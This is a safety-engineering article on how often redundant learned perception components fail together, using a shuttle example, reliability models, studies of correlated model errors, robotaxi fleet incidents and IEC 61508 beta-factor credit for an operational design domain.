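According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, engineers can treat the learned component as not safety-related if an independent safety mechanism can always stop the system or bring it to a safe state. The mechanism must then meet the safety requirements that originally applied to the learned component, and the safety argument no longer depends on whether the two networks fail together. But this works only where a simpler function can keep people safe. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical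 Machine Learning* notes that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

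## Whether bounding the conditions makes failures independent

Without a simpler fallback, the shuttle's safety depends on how often both networks miss the same pedestrian. Keeping the shuttle out of heavy snow removes one cause of these shared misses, but the remaining misses may not be independent. In the 1980s, hardware and software reliability researchers worked out when redundant channels fail independently, and the two groups reached almost the same formulas.

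### Shared environments in hardware

Lindley and Singpurwalla (1986), in *Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system*, considered two parts that fail independently on a test bench, at rates λ₁ and λ₂. In service, the environment multiplies both rates by the same factor, η, which is above 1 in harsh conditions and below 1 in gentle ones. Lai, in a *Letter to the Editor* about the model, gives a simple way to picture this: each part's lifetime in service is its test-bench lifetime divided by η. For a known η, the parts still fail independently:

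P(both survive to time t, given η) = exp(−ηλ₁t) × exp(−ηλ₂t).

Nobody knows η in advance, so Lindley and Singpurwalla give it a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with shape a and rate b. Averaging over η gives

P(both survive to t) = [1 + (λ₁ + λ₂)t/b]^(−a).

Multiplying the two separate survival probabilities gives a different result:

[1 + λ₁t/b]^(−a) × [1 + λ₂t/b]^(−a) = [1 + (λ₁ + λ₂)t/b + λ₁λ₂t²/b²]^(−a).

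The extra term makes the product too small. The parts survive together more often than they would if they were independent, and they also fail together more often, by exactly the same amount. For short service times, the probability of joint failure is about 1 + 1/a times the product of the separate failure probabilities. *On a Generalization of a Model by Lindley and Singpurwalla* (Bandyopadhyay and Basu, 1990) gives the correlation between the two lifetimes as 1/a. With a = 3, the correlation is one third, and joint failure over a short service time is about a third more likely than it would be under independence.

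In this model the dependence comes entirely from uncertainty about the environment. If engineers knew that η was 5, both parts would wear out five times as fast but still independently. Narrowing the range of environments therefore weakens the dependence, but only a single known value of η removes it. Bandyopadhyay and Basu extend the model to parts that sometimes fail together even on the test bench because one shock can hit both, and knowing η would not remove the dependence these shocks cause. *Multivariate Life Distributions Induced by Gamma Process Environments* (Singpurwalla and Youngren, 1989) extends the model to an environment that varies over time and acts as a series of shocks of different sizes. Both parts can then fail at the same instant, which never happens in the original model, where η is constant.

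Hughes (1988), in *A Framework for Dependent Failure Analysis*, uses the word "environment" more broadly, so that it includes the quality of maintenance and manufacture as well as physical conditions such as temperature. A component's failure probability varies from one environment to another. Suppose that a share f_i of demands arises in environment i, where each channel fails with probability p_i, and that the channels fail independently as long as the environment stays the same. Then

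P(both fail) = f₁p₁² + f₂p₂² + … + f_n p_n².

Suppose each of the two flame detectors misses one fire in 1,000 after good maintenance but one in 11 after a careless overhaul that affects both, and that one fire in ten follows such an overhaul. Each detector still misses one fire in 100 overall, but both miss the same fire about once in 1,200 fires, instead of once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. This corresponds to a beta factor of about 8%, although no single event has disabled both detectors. Qualifying them for sea spray would not solve this problem.

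### The same result for software

Software does not wear out, and a program that fails on one input will normally fail on it every time. In Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, the uncertainty lies instead in which program a team happens to write and which demand comes next. Their difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on demand x. (They call it the intensity of coincident errors.)

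If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on demand x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the demands the system may meet gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure probability of one version, so a designer who assumed independence would calculate the probability that both versions fail as E[θ]². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand that can occur is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two identical coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses instead of 25%. When one coin lands tails, the second condition is more likely, so the other coin is also more likely to land tails.

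The variance matters even when the failure rate is low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, versions fail on about one demand in 5,000 on average, and no demand causes more than 10% of them to fail. A one-out-of-two pair would still fail about 145 times as often as it would if the versions failed independently. For systems that take a majority vote, they calculated that bringing the failure probability below one in a billion would require 17 versions, compared with five under independence.

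The derivation applies whether or not people wrote the programs. For the shuttle, the versions could be all the networks that a particular training process might have produced, and θ(x) the share of them that would miss pedestrian x. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found the predicted excess of shared failures in 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds.

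Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes the average pair of programs. A particular pair might share every fault, or might never fail together because its programs fail on different demands. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) makes the same point with an experiment in which 27 people wrote the same program. Groups of three versions with majority voting were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, but some groups were considerably worse than some single versions, so a developer has to evaluate the actual pair.

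The shuttle's networks also have different designs, so a demand that is hard for one may be easier for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow for this by giving each development method its own difficulty function. Both channels fail on demand x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and the average is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

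The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both methods. It is negative if demands that are difficult for one are easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independence predicts. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that this is also possible in theory for hardware. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They do expect two different methods to do better than the same method used twice, if the versions are equally reliable.

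### The shuttle with and without snow

The following figures are invented. Within any one condition, both networks are assumed to have the same miss rate and to miss pedestrians independently of each other.

| Condition | Share of pedestrians | Miss rate of each network | Contribution to joint misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary scenes | 97% | 0.0001 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Low sun on a wet road | 1% | 0.05 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
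| Heavy snow | 2% | 0.2 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Each contribution is the share multiplied by the square of the miss rate. The contributions add up to 8.25 × 10⁻⁴, so both networks miss about one pedestrian in 1,200. Snow accounts for 97% of these shared misses.

The next table shows the effect of excluding heavy snow from the ODD, first with perfect enforcement and then with a runtime monitor that lets through a tenth of the snow demands. All probabilities are per pedestrian the shuttle meets while operating.

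| Domain | One network misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Second misses, given that the first has |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No limit | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 8.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 18% |
| No snow | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2% |
| A tenth of the snow | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10.5% |

Excluding snow from the ODD makes joint misses about 32 times rarer. The last column, which is effectively the beta factor, falls from 18% to about 4%. But joint misses are still about 69 times as frequent as independence would predict, compared with 39 times without the limit, so by this measure the exclusion has moved the pair further from independence. Each network now has a much lower average miss rate, and most of its remaining misses come from low sun, which affects both.

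The benefit also depends heavily on the monitor. If the monitor lets through a tenth of the snow demands, joint misses are about four times as frequent as with perfect enforcement. Snow is then present for only one pedestrian in 500 but causes three-quarters of the joint misses. The monitor would have to catch about 97% of the snow demands before low sun caused more joint misses than snow.

Even this calculation assumes that the demands the monitor lets through are typical of heavy snow. If the monitor shared the networks' blind spots, and each network missed half of the pedestrians in the snow the monitor failed to detect, the joint miss rate would be about 5.3 × 10⁻⁴.

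### Differences within a condition

If the ODD also excluded low sun on a wet road, only ordinary scenes would remain in the table. These are all assumed to be equally difficult, so the two networks would fail independently, and both would miss one pedestrian in 100 million.

Suppose instead that one ordinary pedestrian in 1,000 is a small child, that each network misses 10% of these children, and that neither misses anyone else. Each network's miss rate in ordinary scenes is still 0.0001, so a test report that gave only averages would look the same. But one pedestrian in 100,000 now goes undetected by both networks, 1,000 times as many as before.

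Littlewood and colleagues separate this effect from differences between conditions:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + C_between + C_within.

C_between measures how the two failure rates vary together across conditions. C_within is the average tendency of the channels to fail on the same demands within a condition. With snow excluded, the original shuttle example has a C_between of about 2.51 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from low sun, and a C_within of zero by assumption. In the example with the children, C_between is zero and C_within accounts for almost every joint miss.

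Removing a condition from the domain removes its contribution to both terms, but cannot reduce C_within in the conditions that remain. Defining conditions more finely can move some of the hidden differences into C_between, where developers can see them. For example, a separate test result for small children would have revealed the problem. But the shuttle cannot exclude children from its route, so its developers would have to improve the networks.

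Littlewood and colleagues expect C_within to usually be positive, because demands of the same kind tend to cause similar problems for both designers. They therefore suggest that a regulator use a calculation like the one in the first table to limit what a developer may claim. With snow excluded, the best figure the shuttle's developers could claim would be 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. The true figure is probably worse, and they would have to measure how much worse.

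### Surviving a shared stress

Environmental qualification does not make failures independent either. Suppose that 1% of the demands on two pressure transmitters occur in the steam from a pipe break, and that each transmitter fails on one in 1,000 of the other demands. Unqualified transmitters always fail in the steam, as Blanchard and Youngblood assumed in their risk model. Qualified ones fail in it once in 100 times. If failures are independent once the conditions are known, the joint failure probabilities are

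unqualified: 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 1² ≈ 0.01;

qualified: 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.01² ≈ 0.000002.

Qualification makes joint failure about 5,000 times rarer, but it is still 68% more likely than independence would predict, because both transmitters are still more likely to fail in steam than in ordinary conditions. They may not fail independently within the steam either. If an error in the ageing test meant that they always failed together, the probability of joint failure in the steam would be 1% instead of 0.01%. This is still much better than unqualified equipment, which is certain to fail in the steam.

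Surviving a shared stress and failing independently are separate properties, and independence is not desirable by itself. Two networks that each missed one pedestrian in five in every type of scene would fail independently, and both would miss one pedestrian in 25.

Each condition's contribution to the joint miss rate is its share of demands multiplied by the square of each network's failure probability in that condition. A domain limit lowers the share, while qualification lowers the failure probability. A monitor that catches nine-tenths of the snow demands therefore reduces the contribution from snow tenfold. If developers instead cut each network's miss rate in snow tenfold, to 0.02, the contribution would fall a hundredfold. The joint miss rate would then be 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of the rate with the monitor, and the shuttle could keep running in the snow.

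This advantage shrinks if the two networks miss the same pedestrians in snow. In the worst case, cutting each network's misses tenfold cuts joint misses only tenfold. Excluding snow from the domain avoids these misses because the shuttle stays in its depot. Exclusion is probably the better choice for a condition that the networks handle badly and a monitor can recognise reliably.

### What a domain would have to show

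The case for a verified domain rests on a low miss rate in every permitted condition. Suppose the developers know that one network misses no more than a fraction m of pedestrians in any of them. If the networks fail independently within each condition, then

P(both fail) ≤ m × P(other network fails).

With snow excluded, m is 0.05, so adding the first network makes misses at least 20 times rarer than with the other network alone. The inequality gives a joint miss rate of at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, not far above the 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ calculated earlier. If m were shown to be 0.001, misses would be at least a thousand times rarer. Even if the networks' misses are not independent within each condition, the pair is no worse than the better network.

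The inequality requires a breakdown by condition for only one of the networks. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) develops this kind of argument for a reactor protection system in which one channel contained software and the other only hardware. Engineers had divided demands into fewer than 20 types and estimated the hardware's failure probability for each, but they had only an overall figure for the software. Bishop and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, in which the software's failures occur on the types of demand where the hardware is most likely to fail. They warn that the result is too optimistic if failure probabilities vary within a type of demand, which they consider more likely for software than for hardware.

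For networks, the variation can be extreme. In the earlier example, one pedestrian in 2,000 wears reflective strips that make both networks fail every time. These pedestrians alone would add 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the joint miss rate, about 20 times the total from all other pedestrians once the ODD excludes snow. Evidence for a domain would therefore have to cover recognisable kinds of pedestrian as well as kinds of weather, which takes far more testing.

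Under Littlewood and Miller's formula, failures are independent if difficulty is constant throughout the domain for just one of the two channels. If θ_B is constant, the covariance is zero however much θ_A varies. Suppose the shuttle replaced its second camera network with a distance sensor that missed one pedestrian in 1,000 in every permitted condition, whoever the pedestrian was. The sensor would miss ten times as many pedestrians as the network in ordinary scenes, and more on average. But the joint miss rate would fall from 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, because the sensor would work as well in low sun as at any other time. Even a sensor that missed 4% of pedestrians everywhere would make the pair slightly safer than two camera networks.

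This suggests that developers, who usually choose an ODD to exclude conditions in which the system performs badly, could also look for limits within which one channel performs evenly. For instance, they could stop the shuttle at the rainfall rate where the distance sensor begins to lose targets. However, a small child is a smaller target for both the distance sensor and the camera, whatever the weather limits.

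## How often learned components fail together inside their domain

The shuttle's miss rates so far are invented, so they are not evidence of how often two real networks miss the same pedestrian. Researchers have measured shared errors in image classifiers, language models and AI-written programs. Most took their test inputs from standard collections without first writing an ODD. Those inputs usually resemble the training data, so the results are a reasonable first guide to behaviour inside a domain.

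### From a correlation to a beta factor

Many of these studies report a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if two models' failures are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same inputs. If both networks have the same failure probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

Dividing by p gives the probability that the second network fails when the first has failed, which is p + ρ × (1 − p). When failures are rare, this is almost equal to ρ, so the correlation is roughly the beta factor. The table applies the formula to two networks that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000.

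| Correlation | Both miss | Second misses, given that the first has |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 3,300 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 1,400 | 70% |

Statisticians would usually call a correlation of 0.1 weak, but here it makes joint misses about 100 times as frequent as independence would.

### Models trained on the same data

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared the errors of different kinds of model trained on the same data. To predict Californian house prices, they trained the models on 16,512 examples and tested them on 4,128 new ones. All the correlations between the models' errors were positive. Three of the methods, including two that combine many decision trees, had strongly correlated errors (by the usual convention, a coefficient above 0.7). Two neural networks of different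 sizes also made similar errors.

The image classifiers learned from 2,000 small pictures of common objects and were tested on another 500. Again, similar designs had strongly correlated errors. But the errors of two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, correlated only weakly with those of the other types of model. The errors of logistic regression, a much simpler method, correlated weakly to moderately with those of all the other models.

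These weak correlations are the most encouraging result for redundancy, because they show that different designs can fail on largely different images even when trained on the same ones. However, a convolutional network and a logistic regression differ far more than two modern pedestrian detectors probably would. The researchers also adapted eight large language models to classify financial news, using 900 training and 900 test examples, and found more widespread correlations than among the image classifiers. They attribute this to the language models' similar architectures.

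Giving two models different inputs did not always help. Li, Sarna and Lin trained eight house-price models of the same type, each without one of the eight input variables, and found moderate to strong correlations between all of them. The correlations were strongest among four models that each lacked a minor variable, because all four still relied on location and income. Giving a second channel different inputs therefore helps little if both channels share the most important ones.

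A further experiment adapted the same general-purpose networks to several tasks. Networks that had low error rates on one image task tended to have low error rates on the others. This correlation is between averages over whole test sets, so it does not show that two models fail on the same input. It is more relevant to the risk of building many products on one network than to the risk that two channels miss the same pedestrian.

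The study has no stated ODD, but the researchers drew the test data at random from the same collections as the training data. They deliberately did not optimise accuracy, partly so that the errors would vary more. That choice makes the results hard to apply to safety equipment. A network that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 has a 61% chance of making no mistakes in a test of 500 pedestrians, which would leave no errors to correlate.

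The house-price coefficients describe how the sizes of the errors vary together, with no threshold for failure. For the classifiers, the researchers used φ_K, a measure suited to categories. It has no sign, so a high value could mean that two models fail on different images, although that is unlikely for two similar networks. The formula above applies to the ordinary correlation coefficient and cannot convert φ_K into a beta factor.

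### Different training and different designs

An earlier study, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), gives more reason for optimism about diversity. It compared 82 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Most comparisons used models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in quality would not distort the result. For each pair of models, the study counted the images that exactly one model classified correctly.

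This number grew as the models' training became less alike. It was lowest when two networks differed only in their random starting values, and rose when they differed in settings, architecture, training objective and finally training data. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the two models, and d is the share of images on which exactly one is right, then

P(both wrong) = (e₁ + e₂ − d) ÷ 2.

For fixed error rates, a larger d therefore means fewer joint errors, but not necessarily independent ones. The researchers' standard network was wrong on 23.5% of images, and a very differently trained model called ALIGN was wrong on 24.5%. If their errors were independent, exactly one of the two would be right on about 36.5% of images.

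Combining these two models raised accuracy to 83.4%, leaving an error rate of 16.6%. If the models failed independently, both would be wrong on 5.8% of images. These two rates are not directly comparable, because the combination can also fail when one model is right but the other is more confident.

A network trained on captioned pictures did better on human-made objects, while the standard network did better on nature. This suggests that a redundant pair may benefit more from separate training data than from separate architectures. The study had no ODD, and some models were trained on images collected very differently from ImageNet's.

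Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) tested whether diversity still helps when images are corrupted in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*. They trained 14 models, formed all 364 possible groups of three, and tested them on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on four kinds of corrupted image, including one with water drops. When the groups decided by majority vote, most did worse on the ordinary photographs than their best member, because two weaker models can outvote a better one. Averaging the models' scores worked better than majority voting.

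The shuttle would avoid this problem because either network can stop it without the other's agreement. But the study also found that diversity did not predict performance under corruption well. The average accuracy of a group's members predicted its improvement better than either of two diversity measures. In a separate experiment, training groups of identical networks with a penalty for similar predictions did not make the groups more resilient. A training method that rewarded the accuracy of both the group and each member helped with three of the four corruptions.

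The same corruption can also cause errors in very different designs. Adding lines to the images cut accuracy from 75.9% to 35.0% for a standard convolutional network and from 80.9% to 61.3% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Even if the two networks failed independently within each set of images, the share of images that both got wrong would rise from about 5% to 25%.

Rosales and colleagues describe the corrupted images as outside the training distribution, because the models had not been trained on such corruptions. A written ODD might still permit them. The shuttle's ODD allows light rain and sets no limit on water on the lens, so a film of drops over both cameras would be an in-domain shift.

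More recent models still share many failures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on visual skills such as counting, tracking and reading. In one comparison, all eight models failed on 461 of 2,876 questions (16%) in each of three attempts. They all failed on more than half of the counting questions. The models came from different families, so the researchers regard the overlap as evidence of a common limitation.

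If the eight models failed independently, each would typically have to fail all three attempts on about 80% of the questions to produce that result. The count of shared failures alone does not establish how far the models depart from independence, because that also depends on their individual failure rates and on how many hard questions the benchmark contains. *HumanSightBench* has no ODD that would set the proportion of hard questions. But the count does show that adding more models, even from different developers, may leave many inputs on which every channel fails.

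### Hard inputs inside an exact domain

The clearest evidence from inside a stated domain comes from ordinary programs, whose specifications can define exactly which inputs are allowed. In a 1986 experiment with 27 programmers, Knight and Leveson found far more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 48 AI-written programs, using a million test inputs drawn at random from the permitted range.

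Five AI coding systems wrote the programs in three programming languages. All the programs had passed 200 acceptance tests, and 27 also made no mistakes on the million inputs. Many of the others failed because of the same error in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Several programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. If the longest side is 10 units and the angle opposite it is 150°, the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through the points has a radius of 10.

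Different AI systems made this mistake in different languages. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different systems for which the researchers could calculate a correlation, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. If the 13 Pascal programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about three inputs, but this happened on 419. Voting among three programs reduced failures on average, but it could not remove a mistake that most of the group shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

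The experiment tests programs rather than learned components. A network that misses small children can't be fixed simply by correcting a line of code, as the circle calculation can. But learned components developed separately can probably also fail on the same hard input.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 224 problems, 12 language models and five programming languages. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and, on average, about 21 edge-case tests, such as the largest permitted input. All tests had to respect the limits in the problem statement, so the edge cases were inside the domain.

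About 66% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases. Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the model helped more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request, but failures were still far from independent.

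The researchers conclude that failures overlap more on edge cases. Their score, which measures the excess of shared failures in standard deviations, rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. But the score increases roughly with the square root of the number of tests, so moving from 10 tests to 21 would raise it from 2.04 to about 3.0 even if the underlying correlation stayed the same. The edge cases may therefore have made the overlap only slightly worse. For a designer, it matters more that the overlap was already substantial on ordinary inputs.

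### Close variants of easy questions

A model can also be unreliable on inputs that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The benchmark has no ODD, and a realistic ODD would hardly distinguish one picture of coffee mugs from another. Likewise, if the shuttle detected the pedestrian in one street scene, that would be limited evidence that it would detect the pedestrian in an almost identical one.

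Kelly and colleagues measured how consistent each model is, not how often two models fail together. The best five models succeeded on every group of questions when allowed four tries, so their failures were mostly intermittent, which redundancy might handle well. If a pedestrian detector also failed intermittently, a second network or the next camera image might catch many of its misses, as long as nothing about the scene made both attempts fail. Testing that would require recording the two networks' answers to the same images.

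### Different sensors and driving systems

Car companies often use different sensors, as well as different networks, to make components less likely to fail together. Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, has one channel that perceives the road only with cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, describe this design and test the related idea that one driving system might detect what another misses.

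The study began with more than 2,500 reports from 2021 in which test vehicles in California dropped out of automated driving. Limitations of the sensors or software caused about five times as many of these events as faults did. This supports the earlier point that a learned component can fail when nothing in it is broken, although the quality of the reports varied between companies.

Fu and colleagues then ran three systems, Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, through the same 11 simulated traffic scenarios. They recorded 42 errors, including 23 missed objects. Apollo missed two, Autoware.Auto four and openpilot 17. In one scenario, a cyclist crossed quickly in front of the car. Apollo detected the bicycle only after it had crossed the car's path, but Autoware.Auto tracked it from the moment it reached the crossroads. Both systems detected objects with lidar in this experiment, so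 the type of sensor does not explain the difference.

This shows that a generally weaker channel can sometimes succeed where a stronger one fails. But the researchers did not report how often all three systems failed together, and a beta factor cannot be estimated from a few examples in 11 scenarios. The systems were also designed for different domains, Apollo for urban driving, Autoware.Auto for parking, and openpilot for highways, while the simulation took place at a crossroads. The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer, for example by ignoring objects outside the view of openpilot's camera, but only Apollo was clearly operating in the kind of place its developers intended.

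All the scenarios had good light and clear weather, so the experiment provides no evidence about rain, fog, spray or glare, where different sensors should be most useful. Fu and colleagues explain that engineers tend to trust cameras more in clear weather and radar more in rain.

Testing two sensors separately does not show how often they fail together. Suppose that in a certain kind of rain a camera channel misses 20% of pedestrians and a radar channel misses 5%. If the failures are independent, both channels miss 1% of pedestrians. But the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%. It is 5% if the camera misses every pedestrian that the radar misses, in which case adding the camera to the radar does not help in that rain. Failures might coincide, for instance, when spray from a passing lorry covers both sensors. To measure the joint miss rate, engineers have to test both channels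 on the same pedestrians in the same weather and compare their failures one by one.

### When a whole fleet stops

Many vehicles can also be disrupted at once, which is a different problem from redundant channels failing together in one vehicle. If both networks in a shuttle miss a child, that shuttle may be the only vehicle affected. In a fleet-wide event, hundreds of vehicles can stop even though their networks are working.

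The best-documented example happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a vehicle also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the vehicles had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and answers took longer. Some vehicles waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

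A backlog of this kind can build up quickly. If remote workers could answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrived, the queue would grow by 10 a minute. After half an hour, a vehicle joining it would have to wait seven and a half minutes. (These figures are invented, as Waymo did not publish its own.)

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo vehicles that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve it in the rest. The total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, not only failures at traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals the same day.

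The shared cause was therefore the remote support, much as the slow shutdown valves in the offshore example shared one hydraulic unit. The overload also affected another safeguard, Waymo's hotline for first responders. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The failures may then have spread from vehicle to vehicle, since a comment published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which may have been another shared cause, although Waymo's own explanation is the backlog.

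A second perception network in each vehicle would not have solved this problem. If either network could stop the vehicle or ask for help, the vehicles might have made even more requests. An ODD for a single vehicle would probably not have solved it either, because the vehicles were in their service area and facing a kind of traffic light they were designed to handle. More of them than usual needed help at once, and no single vehicle can measure that number. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its vehicles that a region has lost power.

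Copies of the same network will normally make the same mistake on the same image, whether they run in a fleet or in a badly designed redundant pair. Vehicles on different streets usually see different images, which spreads their mistakes out over time. But a blackout gives many vehicles a similar problem in the same hour, and low sun over a whole city might do the same.

In a second large event, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway, though the police said nobody was injured. AP reported that the police described a "system malfunction", and Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation. The event shows how widely a shared failure can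 spread, but these reports do not establish that any learned component failed.

### What these studies leave unmeasured

None of these studies measured how often two accurate perception networks miss the same pedestrian while every condition in a written ODD is satisfied. The experiments on programs had exact domains but no learned components. The image classifiers were learned but had no written domain, and many were wrong on a fifth or more of the images, so their correlations may not apply to networks that fail one time in 1,000.

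It isn't clear whether failures would become more or less correlated as components improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from stronger models failed in ways less similar to those from other models, which suggests that better components might share a smaller proportion of their failures. But if training eliminates the easy mistakes and leaves only a few pedestrians whom every network misses, such as a road worker wearing reflective strips, the beta factor will rise towards 100% even as both networks improve.

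The shuttle's developers could measure directly how often its two networks fail together, but they would need a large sample. If one network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, they would need about 100,000 pedestrians to collect 100 misses. If the other network detected all 100 of those pedestrians, the developers could be 95% confident that the beta factor was below about 3% for that mix of conditions. Repeating the measurement for 20 conditions would take about two million pedestrians, and more if misses are rarer in any of them. For each pedestrian, the developers would have to record whether the shuttle was inside its ODD and whether each network succeeded.

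The developers would also have to decide what counts as a miss. The image studies score one picture at a time, but a shuttle takes many pictures as it approaches a pedestrian. Two networks could each miss the pedestrian in half the pictures and still stop the vehicle in time, or they could miss the pedestrian in very few pictures but do so together in the last two seconds. To tell these cases apart, the developers would need recordings of whole encounters with both networks running.

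## What credit a verified domain can earn in a safety assessment

Few assessors will receive recordings of two million pedestrians in which to count joint failures. For hardware, they can credit a defence without such a count, as they do for environmental tests under the IEC 61508-6 checklist. They may be tempted to treat the shuttle's verified ODD as another such test.

### The checklist questions for a network

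Suppose the shuttle scores 50 points on the other questions. The 1997 IEC draft counts sensors with programmable electronics as part of the logic if they are in the same vehicle, so the cameras and computers would get a beta factor of 2%. A "yes" to both environmental questions adds 24 points and lowers beta to 1%. If an assessor applied these values to two networks that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, the claimed rate of joint misses would fall from one in 50,000 to one in 100,000.

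For the cameras and computers, both questions have fairly clear answers. For the networks, most of the wording needs a new definition.

| Wording | Meaning for the hardware | Difficulty for the networks | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All relevant environmental influences" | A familiar list, such as temperature, vibration, shock and humidity | Reflective strips or low sun may matter, and no list includes every such detail | Random samples from the real route, which can contain influences nobody listed |
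| "Appropriate level" | A severity set by a recognised standard | A network can fail in mild conditions after passing in severe ones | Tests at several levels, with a required miss rate at each |
| The range over which the system "has been tested" | Everything between the tested limits | An image can satisfy every limit and still differ from anything in the tests | Enough demands in each condition, with both networks' results for every demand |
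| "Without the use of external environmental control" | No reliance on, for example, air conditioning | The shuttle relies on a monitor or an operator to keep it out of heavy snow | A measured rate at which the shuttle enters snow undetected |

The last row poses a problem for treating an ODD as a defence. If the monitor fails, both cameras are exposed to the snow, so a strict assessor would answer "no" to that question for any domain that depends on active enforcement.

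Better definitions would still not justify giving an ODD the same points. The checklist's points rest on engineering judgement about hardware, and even for hardware they may not match the failures that occur. Govardhan Rao calculated that environmental defences carry 28% of the checklist's weight, but the environment caused 3% of the failures in a set of 30 common-cause events from the train maker Alstom. That low share might mean the defences worked. Nobody has comparable records for redundant networks from which to judge how many points an ODD deserves.

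Half of the points for environmental testing also assume that the channels fail at different times, so that a diagnostic test can catch one failure before the other occurs. But two networks that miss the same child do so during the same few seconds, which leaves no earlier failure to catch. A monitor might still detect the child in some other way.

The checklist's highest beta factor for logic is 5%, given to a system that earns no points. In the earlier example where both networks missed some small children, the second network missed 10% of the pedestrians the first one missed, which is twice that value. According to the draft, its values are lower than usual because other parts of the standard should already have reduced systematic failures. An assessor would need a similar reason to expect few systematic failures in a trained network.

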